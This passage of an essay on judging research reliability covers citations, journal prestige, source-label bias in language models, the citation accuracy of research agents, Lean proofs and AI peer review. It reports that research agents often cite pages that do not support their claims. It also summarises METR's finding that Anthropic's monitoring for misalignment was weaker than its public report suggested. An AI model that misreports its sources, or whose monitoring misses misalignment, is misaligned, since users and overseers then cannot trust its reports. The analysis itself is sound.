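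Larger studies find little relationship in either direction. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate the chance of replication for 14,126 papers from six leading psychology journals. Neither a paper's citation count nor the prestige of the author's university was related to that estimate. The study covers far more papers than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's, but it relies on predictions where theirs used actual replications. Dougherty and Horne (2022) combined 190 replication attempts with an automated check of 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences. Citation counts and journal impact factors were weak and inconsistent predictors of accurate statistics, strong evidence and successful replication, and higher values sometimes predicted worse results.

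Together, these results put the likelihood ratio for a high citation count close to 1. They don't justify treating a highly cited paper as suspect, though people sometimes use the 2021 study that way.

A replication is much stronger evidence than a citation count. Suppose a finding is as likely to be true as false, and another team repeats the study with enough participants to detect a real effect 90% of the time. If there is no effect, a conventional test will still give a significant result in the expected direction 2.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a success is 0.90/0.025 = 36, which raises the probability that the finding is true from 50% to 97%. The ratio for a failure is 0.10/0.975, or about 0.1, which lowers the probability to 9%. A citation count with a ratio of 1.2 would raise it only to 55%. True effects tend to be smaller than published ones, so real replications often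 have a lower chance of detecting them than planned, and a failure is usually weaker evidence against a finding than this example suggests.

### Do prestigious journals publish more reliable work?

In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Brembs (2018) reviewed studies that measured the quality of methods directly. In crystallography, models of protein structures in high-ranking journals contained more errors. In neuroscience, a journal's impact factor had no clear relationship with statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. In genetics, spreadsheet errors that turn gene names into dates were more common in the supplements of higher-ranking journals.

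Brembs has long criticized the journal system and chose the studies to support an argument, so the review isn't a neutral sample. The spreadsheet result may partly reflect the larger data files that come with papers in top journals. But Dougherty and Horne reached a similar conclusion about impact factors from a much larger dataset. The evidence that prestige improves reliability is weak at best.

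A journal can review papers more strictly than another and still publish less reliable ones if it prefers surprising claims. Suppose an ordinary journal chooses among claims that are 50% likely to be true, and its review doubles the odds for those it accepts. The odds rise from 1 to 2, so two-thirds of its papers will be right. A prestigious journal chooses among surprising claims that are 20% likely to be true, and its stricter review multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so only half its papers will be right. These figures are invented, but they show why an assistant can't infer a paper's reliability from the strictness of its referees alone. It also needs to consider how plausible the claim was before review.

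The newest large replication results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA that tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Its researchers repeated studies from 164 papers in established journals, and by their main criterion about half the papers replicated. The repeated effects were on average less than half as large as the original ones. All of these papers had passed peer review, so a scale that rates them highly for that reason can't distinguish the ones that replicated from the rest.

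None of this research covers AI safety, where experiments are often quick to repeat but a result may depend on one company's model. The field seems to have no replication project large enough to estimate how well citations or a famous venue predict that a result will replicate.

### Citations arrive late

A citation appears only after someone has read a paper, finished work of their own and made it public. Betley's team posted their preprint in February 2025, and the three main follow-ups took until the end of June to appear. The citation count was least useful during those four months, when readers had the most reason to wonder whether the effect was real. Once the follow-ups were out, an assistant could read them and learn that OpenAI had reproduced the effect, which made the number of other papers mentioning it nearly irrelevant.

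Citations are also split among the versions of a paper. The Longterm Wiki's entry for the Nature article lists only six citations, although several teams had built on the finding before Nature published it. Presumably most of them had cited the preprint or the conference paper. A database that merges the versions will show a much larger number.

Some tools correct for a paper's age. Keenious uses field-weighted citation impact, which divides a paper's citations by the average for works of the same field, year and type. A paper with 12 citations where the average is 4 scores 3. This is fairer to new work than a raw count, but it is very noisy at first. If papers from the current year average 0.2 citations, a paper with one citation, perhaps from a friendly colleague, scores 5, while a paper with none scores 0.

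The correction doesn't help with works that the database leaves out. Keenious counts only citations from publications in its own index, so a long forum discussion of a paper adds nothing to the paper's count. A forum post that changed how researchers think about a problem may have no citation count.

A citation count also doesn't distinguish approval from dispute. Schreiber and Goldstein dispute some of what Betley's team concluded, but their paper adds one to the count, just as a passing mention in an introduction would. An assistant learns more by reading three citing papers that tested the claim than by knowing that 300 papers cite it.

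### Rating the text instead

An alternative is to have AI rate the paper itself. The company QED Science did this with a score for originality and validity, and in July 2026 it published a list of what it called the best 1% of the past year's preprints. *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) reports the dispute that followed. The company said its score estimated quality more accurately and with less bias than journal rank. A. Sina Booeshaghi objected that the company had neither shown this nor released its code.

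In the company's best test, experts looked at 100 preprints whose scores disagreed with the standing of the journals that later published them. The experts gave a confident verdict on 70 and agreed with the score on slightly more than 64% of those, or about 45. That is better than chance and suggests that the score adds information beyond journal rank. It doesn't show that the score is accurate, because the experts were unsure about the other 30 and the test left out every paper on which the two measures agreed and were both wrong.

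QED also compared its scores with the journals that eventually published the preprints. This is weak validation for a measure meant to improve on journal rank, since a score that matched journal rank perfectly would add nothing. An assistant would also need separate scores for originality and validity, because QED combines them and could rank a sound replication below a novel result that is less likely to be true.

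### What a company knows and what it wants

The Longterm Wiki rates company sites 4, which places a safety report from Anthropic or OpenAI above a preprint by an independent team. One argument for this ranking is that only the company knows exactly how it trained an unreleased model, which tests it ran and what its monitoring caught. But the company also has a stake in what readers conclude.

Anthropic's risk report shows why one rating can't cover both a paper's conclusion and the argument for it. The company argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In October 2026, the non-profit METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's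 safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but its reason for agreeing matters more to anyone who wants to apply that conclusion to a later model. Limited capability protects people only until a more capable model is released, whereas a reliable safeguard might keep working. An assistant that cites the report for a model released after July 2026 is extending the claim beyond its evidence.

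METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even when a company describes its own actions, every statement may be accurate while the selection gives too favourable a picture. Withholding examples can be legitimate, for instance to avoid teaching people how to evade the monitoring, but a reader of the public page can't tell how much the missing examples would change the picture.

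A company's self-interest affects the credibility of some of its statements much more than others. Suppose a company would announce that a risk is low in 95% of cases where that is true, and in 60% of cases where it is false, because it has persuaded itself or has looked in the wrong places. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so the announcement raises a probability of 50% only to 61%. Suppose the same company would admit a serious fault in its own model in half the cases where the fault exists, and in 1% of cases where it doesn't. The ratio is then 50, and an admission raises a probability of 50% to 98%. These numbers are again invented, but admissions against interest really are stronger evidence than reassurances, which is also why the AI 2027 forecasters' concessions were more informative than their denials. OpenAI's report that its own GPT-4o became misaligned after training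 on wrong answers is credible for the same reason.

Candour can also benefit a company by attracting staff and reassuring regulators, so an admission can still be self-interested. Publicity can be a motive too. Yates (2026), in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, argues that AI companies use scientific publications to generate excitement before they sell shares to the public, and gives OpenAI's announcement of a solution to a famous problem in fluid dynamics as an example. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how common the practice is. Even if Yates is right, the motive doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, and motive matters most where outsiders have to rely on the company's word.

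An assistant can assess each claim on a company page separately. It can normally accept that the company ran the tests it describes, say that the company was testing its own product, and look for an outside assessment of the conclusion. For the risk report, it could write: "Anthropic judged the risk from its models to be low as of July 2026. The outside evaluator METR thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but found the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment."

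## Which sources language models believe

Even if a search tool ignored venue and citations, the language model reading the results could still favour some sources because of its training. Researchers test for this by changing the source label while keeping the content fixed. In these experiments, a model "believes" a source to the extent that the source's label makes the model more likely to give that source's answer, agree with its text or select its page.

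### Two invented sources that disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact and asked which value was right. Earlier research had mostly varied the evidence itself. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), for example, studied how the relevance and style of evidence affect models' answers, but not whether it matters who supplied the evidence.

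Schuster and colleagues created tables of facts about 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other things. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of about equally plausible tables. A model can't have learned a fictional person's birthday beforehand, so its answer has to come from the tables.

For a similar reason, they invented names for the government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users that served as sources. If a real newspaper had appeared in a table, the answer might have reflected that paper's fame or politics rather than a general trust in newspapers. In a separate check, every model assigned at least 98% of these names to the intended type.

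One item concerns Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner. A table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives her date of birth as 14 August 1987, and a table from the user @AthleticRecess3286 gives 15 October 1986. The tables agree on everything else. With some invented percentages, the measurement works like this:

1. The researchers show both tables without sources and record the probability of each answer. Suppose the model gives the 1987 date 48%.
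2. They add the two sources and ask again. Suppose the 1987 date now gets 60%.
3. They subtract the first figure from the second. The labels have moved the answer 12 percentage points towards the registry.
4. They repeat this with the tables in the opposite order, because many models favour an answer for its position, and average over all the pairs.

The subtraction removes any preference for the date itself.

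All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either kind of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favouring large numbers.

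The ranking may be reasonable. A civil registry is probably better evidence of a birthday than an anonymous account, and the tables contain nothing else that could settle the question. Because the label is the only evidence, the experiment can't show whether a model would still follow it after reading a detailed methods section.

Two other results are more worrying. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even for tables without sources. Asking a model which sources it trusts is also an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. In 38 of the 195 cases compared, the model clearly favoured one source when asked directly and the other when it had to resolve a conflict.

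### A copy counts almost as much as a second witness

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the users' answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models chose its answer over the government's, even when both copies came from the same user. When it appeared only once, they still preferred the government's answer, even though two users supported the other one.

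Showing the same user's table again adds no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1), so it should not have changed the answer. A second user might have known the date independently, so their copy should have counted as some evidence, but putting a new name on the second copy added only about four points to the effect of repetition. The models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared. A research assistant that did the same could give retellings of a single claim, like those about bixonimania, more weight than a correction from a better source.

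The researchers first tried telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on 1,500 conflicts. Training compared the new model's answers with those of the original and minimised

0.2 × D(original without repetition, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, new with repetition)

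D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second trains the model to answer as if each table had appeared only once.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on new entities and on source types that it had not met in training, with an added instruction to consider credibility. The figures are in percentage points:

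| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The remedy removed almost four-fifths of the repetition effect, but it also changed two other preferences, weakening one by more than a quarter and nearly tripling the other. It has not been tested on larger models or on ordinary web pages, where copies are usually paraphrases. It also doesn't teach a model to distinguish a retelling from a replication, because the training only covers repeated tables.

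### Labels on opinions, applicants and abstracts

Other experiments have changed the label on texts that models had to judge, though none of them asked for a summary of research.

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Science Advances, 2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models had written the statements themselves. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with an author named, such as another AI model, "a person" or "a person from China".

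The preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when no author was given, average agreement between models was above 90% for every combination tested. When the statements were attributed to a Chinese author, all four models agreed with them less. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, at about 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should support the official position, which has nothing to do with whether the argument is good.

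The University of Zurich's press release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* highlights a drop in agreement of up to 75% on Taiwan, but the average effect was much smaller. The study also measures agreement with opinions, so it doesn't show that a model would disbelieve a Chinese team's experimental result.

A second experiment appears to be about journals but is really about people. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four small models to score applicants from 0 to 10 for scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and public policy funding. The applicants had the same qualifications, but the researchers varied the university and the journal in which the applicant had published. The average scores were:

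| | MIT | University of Guayaquil |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 7.971 | 7.822 |
| *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* | 6.225 | 5.694 |

The journal's effect is the average difference between the rows, (1.746 + 2.128)/2 = 1.94 points. The university's effect is the average difference between the columns, (0.149 + 0.531)/2 = 0.34 points. Journal prestige therefore had 5.7 times the effect of university prestige.

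That ratio depends on which journals are compared. *Nature* is one of the best-known journals in the world, and the other is a small specialist journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Comparing *Nature* with another well-known journal would probably have given a much lower figure. A paper in *Nature* is also a real achievement, which an employer may reasonably consider when hiring a researcher, though considering it for a business loan is harder to justify. The models never judged whether a paper's findings were true.

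*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to research reading. The researchers had an AI model write two paraphrases of a recent preprint's title and abstract, labeled each with a different journal or conference, and asked 12 models to choose one. Both paraphrases described the same work, so any consistent choice had to come from the label.

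The models took the field into account. They chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. When the researchers replaced the names with each venue's h5-index, a measure of how often others cite its recent papers, the models consistently favoured the higher number. The h5-index is poor evidence about a particular finding, because citations predict replication only weakly. The test included journals, conferences and workshops, but no preprint servers or forums.

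### What search agents select

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) included preprints in a test with live web searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, they gave 12 models requests for products, hotels and academic papers. For each request, a model saw the title, an excerpt and the web address of up to ten results, and selected the ones worth showing to the user. It could not open the pages.

The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated the list so that each result appeared in every position. They then calculated how much more or less often a model would select a site's results than those of an average site. For academic searches, the scores across the 12 models were:

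| Site | What it mainly hosts | Preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Computational linguistics papers | +16 to +47 |
| PMLR | Machine-learning conference papers | +16 to +46 |
| arXiv | Preprints | +16 to +34 |
| Springer | Journal articles and books | +6 to +25 |
| ScienceDirect | Journal articles | −1 to +18 |
| Medium | Blog posts | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | Discussions | −38 to −21 |

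Every model favoured arXiv more than ScienceDirect or Springer, so these agents do not generally avoid preprints. Many of the requests concerned machine learning, where most important papers are on arXiv, and the result might differ in medicine. Part of arXiv's advantage may also come from the excerpts, since an arXiv page shows the full abstract.

The web address alone still affected which academic results models selected. When the researchers swapped only the addresses, models selected a result 9 to 21 points more often with a favoured site's address than with an avoided one's.

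This can lead agents to choose a worse paper over a better one. The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents chose the worse one in 48–70% of cases, depending on the model. When the sites were swapped, they did so in 1–9% of cases.

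For AI safety, the main concern is that agents avoid blogs and discussion sites, so they could skip a useful forum post without reading it. But LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were not among the 20 most frequent sites in the academic searches, so it is unclear whether agents treat them like Reddit or like arXiv.

In a further experiment with invented shop names, Song and colleagues showed how such preferences can arise. They trained three models on pairs of products, and one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of pairs. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good. They had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut, and a model could learn a similar shortcut about journals if the better answers in its training data usually cited them.

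Telling a model to ignore the source does little. Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news outlet, and the bias hardly fell and sometimes grew. When Song's team told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, their choices barely changed. Hiding the names and addresses worked better, narrowing the gap between favoured and avoided sites by about 12 points. Supplying missing information also helped. When a listing lacked a price, models relied on assumptions about the shop, and adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. If papers work the same way, an agent that sees only a title and an excerpt will rely on the venue more than one that has read the methods.

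### Working links and unsupported claims

An agent that selects good sources can still misreport them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested this with 14 models acting as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. Software extracted each claim with its link, and the team checked three things:

- **Link:** whether the cited page opens.
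- **Relevance:** whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, according to an AI judge.
- **Factual accuracy:** whether the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates, again according to an AI judge. The claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain.

For the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but factual accuracy ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic therefore learns very little about whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

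"Factual accuracy" is a misleading name, because the test checks only whether the cited page supports the claim. An agent can pass by accurately repeating a false source, or fail on a true claim because it linked to the wrong page. None of the three scores measures whether the agent chose a trustworthy source.

The scores may also be somewhat too low, because the software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Some of those sentences may be the agent's own reasoning, which the citation was never meant to support.

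More searching made the citations worse. The team limited two models to between 2 and 150 uses of their search tools:

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of about 42%, by which they mean percentage points. The drop was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The team suspects that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. That fits the pattern, but longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The difference between the two models suggests that the decline isn't inevitable, and newer models may handle long searches better.

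### How to test a preprint against a journal article

None of these experiments measures whether a model believes a preprint or forum post when a journal article contradicts it. Schuster's team tested belief in birthdays and similar facts. Song's team included arXiv but measured only which results an agent selected.

A direct test could combine the two designs. Researchers would write two reports on an invented question, such as whether a certain training method makes a fictional model less deceptive. One report would be sound, and the other would reach the opposite conclusion and contain a fault a careful reader could find, such as test questions that also appear in the training data. The researchers would present one report as a journal article and the other as an arXiv preprint or LessWrong post, then swap the labels. They would show some models only the abstracts and others the full texts,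 and ask each model how likely it is that the training method works.

The measure of interest is how much the label changes the probability that a model gives to the sound report's conclusion. Some invented results show how to read it:

| What the model reads | Sound report labelled as forum post | Sound report labelled as journal article | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts only | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
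| Full texts, model A | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| Full texts, model B | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

It is reasonable for the venue label to have some effect when a model sees only the abstracts, because the fault isn't visible there. Once the content reveals the fault, the label loses most of its effect on model A. Model B has the same evidence but still relies on the label, which is venue snobbery.

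The test would also need a version without venue labels. If model B finds the fault in that version, hiding the venues until it has judged the methods could solve the problem. If it still misses the fault, it is using the venue in place of a check it can't perform, and without the venue it would have to guess.

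## Can a model check the paper itself?

The better an assistant can check a paper's content, the less it needs to rely on where the paper appeared. Checking works best in mathematics, because a computer can sometimes verify an entire proof.

### A proof that a computer has checked

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps. Researchers had used it since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard.

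The proof did not appear in a journal. OpenAI released it through its own website, and in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* the company describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that he co-writes. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

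2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction log log n / √(log n) is 0.66 for n = 2^100, 0.13 for n = 2^10,000 and 0.02 for n = 2^1,000,000. It eventually makes the exponent smaller than cn for any c, so the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone finds it convincing. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow.

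People still have to confirm that Lean checked the right theorem:

- **The definitions and the statement.** A theorem about running time needs a formal definition of an algorithm and of a step. If the definition let an algorithm look up the answer in a single step, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would accept its proof all the same.
- **The axioms.** An author can add the hard part of a proof as an assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this is easy to check.
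- **The difference between the paper and the code.** OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. This bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but an assistant that quotes the exact formula from the paper is going beyond what Lean verified.

Within a day, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the Lean statement for the weaker bound and found that it correctly expresses the intended result (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). Checking a statement takes much less work than refereeing a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a 249-page release that comes with a list of its twelve main results, giving the name of each formal statement and the axioms behind it. Someone checking the translation into Lean has to read only those twelve statements.

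The Lean proof also doesn't cover the conclusions people draw from the theorem. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that the hardness results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. An assistant should report the theorem as proved but reject a headline claiming that AI can now solve hard scheduling problems quickly.

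Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves credit for it, because the proof is equally valid whoever that is. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the fluid-flow problem after learning of a method he was using with a colleague. OpenAI denies this.

An assistant should not count a missing Lean proof against a paper in complexity theory. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains that some facts are very hard to formalise even though they are so obvious that authors never mention them. One example is that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can combine strings of bits in a reasonable time. A correct proof may also appear before its Lean version. OpenAI released its proof that L = BPL, a result about computing with little memory, and added a Lean version later.

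### AI reviews and well-paid experts

Most AI safety papers report experiments or make arguments that no proof checker can verify, but an assistant can still review them as a referee would. The most favourable evidence that AI does this well comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, by two Harvard researchers (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

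Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had the same guidelines as the experts and no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and web access, and averaged 12.4 searches per review. King and Worthington used GPT-5.5, from a different company, as the judge to avoid having a model grade its own work. GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews twice, in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

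The results strongly favoured the AI:

- According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review with web access in 132 of 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order.
- Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each without knowing who had written the reviews. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.
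- In a check of individual claims against the manuscripts, 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the experts. The AI had no web access for these reviews.

EconoTimes noticed that the paper's text reports 132 preferences for the AI in the first result, while a chart appears to show 134. The discrepancy makes no practical difference.

An AI judge may prefer the way AI writes. However, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI kept its lead when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. GPT-5.5 and the editors made their main comparisons without the manuscripts, so they could have rewarded a criticism that sounded good but was wrong. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports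 a later check in which GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This result and the count of false claims make it unlikely that the AI won on style alone.

More importantly, the study can't show how many errors the AI missed, because nobody knew how many the manuscripts contained. It also didn't track what authors did with the reviews. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses, although the result doesn't make the service's reviewers look good.

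Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. Dolan mentions two studies. In one, which covered 119 BMJ Open manuscripts, ChatGPT's comments were less detailed and less varied than those of the human reviewers. In the other, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. When Carnegie Mellon University tested its AI reviewing tool, scientists judged each criticism separately, and the older GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The advantage seems to depend on the model, the field and the measure.

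### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can measure what a reviewer misses by putting a known error into a paper. Hamroun (2026) did this in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* with 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Four models, two of them open, reviewed every article in its original form and again with one flaw added to its methods or statistics. The weakest model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest 60.5%.

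The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews of the original articles (75.6%). One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Human referees also disagree about individual papers, but this gap is so wide that the verdict depends mostly on which model is used. A model that recommends major revision for every paper provides no evidence about any of them, since its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.

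Hamroun treats the harsh verdicts as a sign that the models can't recognise sound work. This is only partly convincing, because published articles can have serious faults, so some of the criticism may have been right. The detection rates are stronger evidence, since Hamroun knew where each planted flaw was.

They also show that a model finding no flaw is only weak evidence that the paper has none. Suppose 30% of papers contain a flaw of this kind and the models never raise false alarms. The probability that a paper has such a flaw then falls from 30% to 14% if the strongest of the four models finds none, but only to 26% if the weakest finds none. With false alarms, both figures would be higher.

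Hamroun's results are compatible with King and Worthington's. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human ones, while Hamroun tested whether AI reviews caught a known flaw, and an AI can do better than human reviewers and still miss many faults. If a manuscript has ten faults and the AI finds six while the expert finds three, a judge will prefer the AI review even though it missed four. Three in ten is realistic for human reviewers, since the BMJ's found about a third of the errors planted in the papers they reviewed.

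The models and tasks also differed. King and Worthington used one leading model at its highest reasoning setting, while half of Hamroun's models were open. Advice for authors is also useful without a recommendation to accept or reject the paper. Turner accepts that AI can help authors improve a paper but thinks an accountable person should decide what to publish. An assistant should likewise use a model's specific criticisms and ignore its recommendation.

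### Missing information and shared blind spots

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

Omissions matter for an assistant because a paper can mislead without containing a false sentence. Nature's article on emergent misalignment leaves out the 6% rate, and a model would have had to ask whether the team had tried other questions to discover it.

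Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many wrong criticisms came with the 93 catches. CMU's figures suggest that there can be many. Its tool makes 4.7 criticisms per paper, and the benchmark counts 95.5% of them as good, which is about 4.5 good criticisms and 0.2 bad ones. A rival tool makes 18.6 per paper, with 57.6% counted as good, or about 10.7 good and 7.9 bad. The longer list may be better for an assistant that can check each criticism, but one that passes criticisms straight to the user needs the shorter list.

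Planted-flaw tests have their own weaknesses. One is that the planted flaw may not be a real flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test on machine-learning experiments, checked for this by having people pick the sounder of two designs and then judge whether the planted flaw was fair. Another is that AI may do the scoring. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a panel of models to decide whether 12 reviewing systems had found its planted errors. When one of the researchers repeated the scoring by hand for one astrophysics paper, the detection rate was 31.1%, compared with the panel's 34.8%. The difference is small, but in all five disagreements the panel had wrongly counted an error as found.

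Asking several models does not provide several independent opinions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the models failed to mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The eight models' ratings matched other people's ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

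Wei's team gave no credit for faults that only the models found, so the study measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. It still gives an assistant reason not to treat eight models' high ratings of a paper as eight independent pieces of evidence, because the models may all have missed the same fault.

### Searching arXiv for false theorems

A mathematical error can be easy to confirm once someone has found it. For example, a theorem about all numbers of some kind is false if it fails for just one of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich summarises a study that he and colleagues did for the project MathArena. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded how serious the error was.

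| Worst finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Gap in the wording, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

AI found something wrong in 64% of the earlier papers, but nearly all these faults were gaps in wording or easily fixed errors, such as a theorem that fails only in a special case its author forgot to exclude. An assistant that reported the percentage without this explanation would mislead most readers.

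Gehrunger thinks major errors probably became rarer because authors now check their drafts with AI and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger they do this. Another possible explanation Gehrunger offers is that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that AI wrote, in which case some of the errors would still be there. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged AI use.

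The second group has only 137 papers. The percentages correspond to 39 major errors in the earlier papers and two in the later ones. At the earlier rate, the second group would be expected to have about eight, and two or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The decline is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% in the later papers. The two groups may also have differed in their fields or authors. Comparing papers by authors who did and did not check their drafts with AI would test Gehrunger's explanation more directly.

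The method also detects only false theorems. A true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample, so it would pass. A false theorem may pass too, if the model fails to find a counterexample. An assistant that runs this check can report a counterexample as proof of an error, but if it finds none, it should say only that it searched and found none.

### Repeated reviews and manipulation

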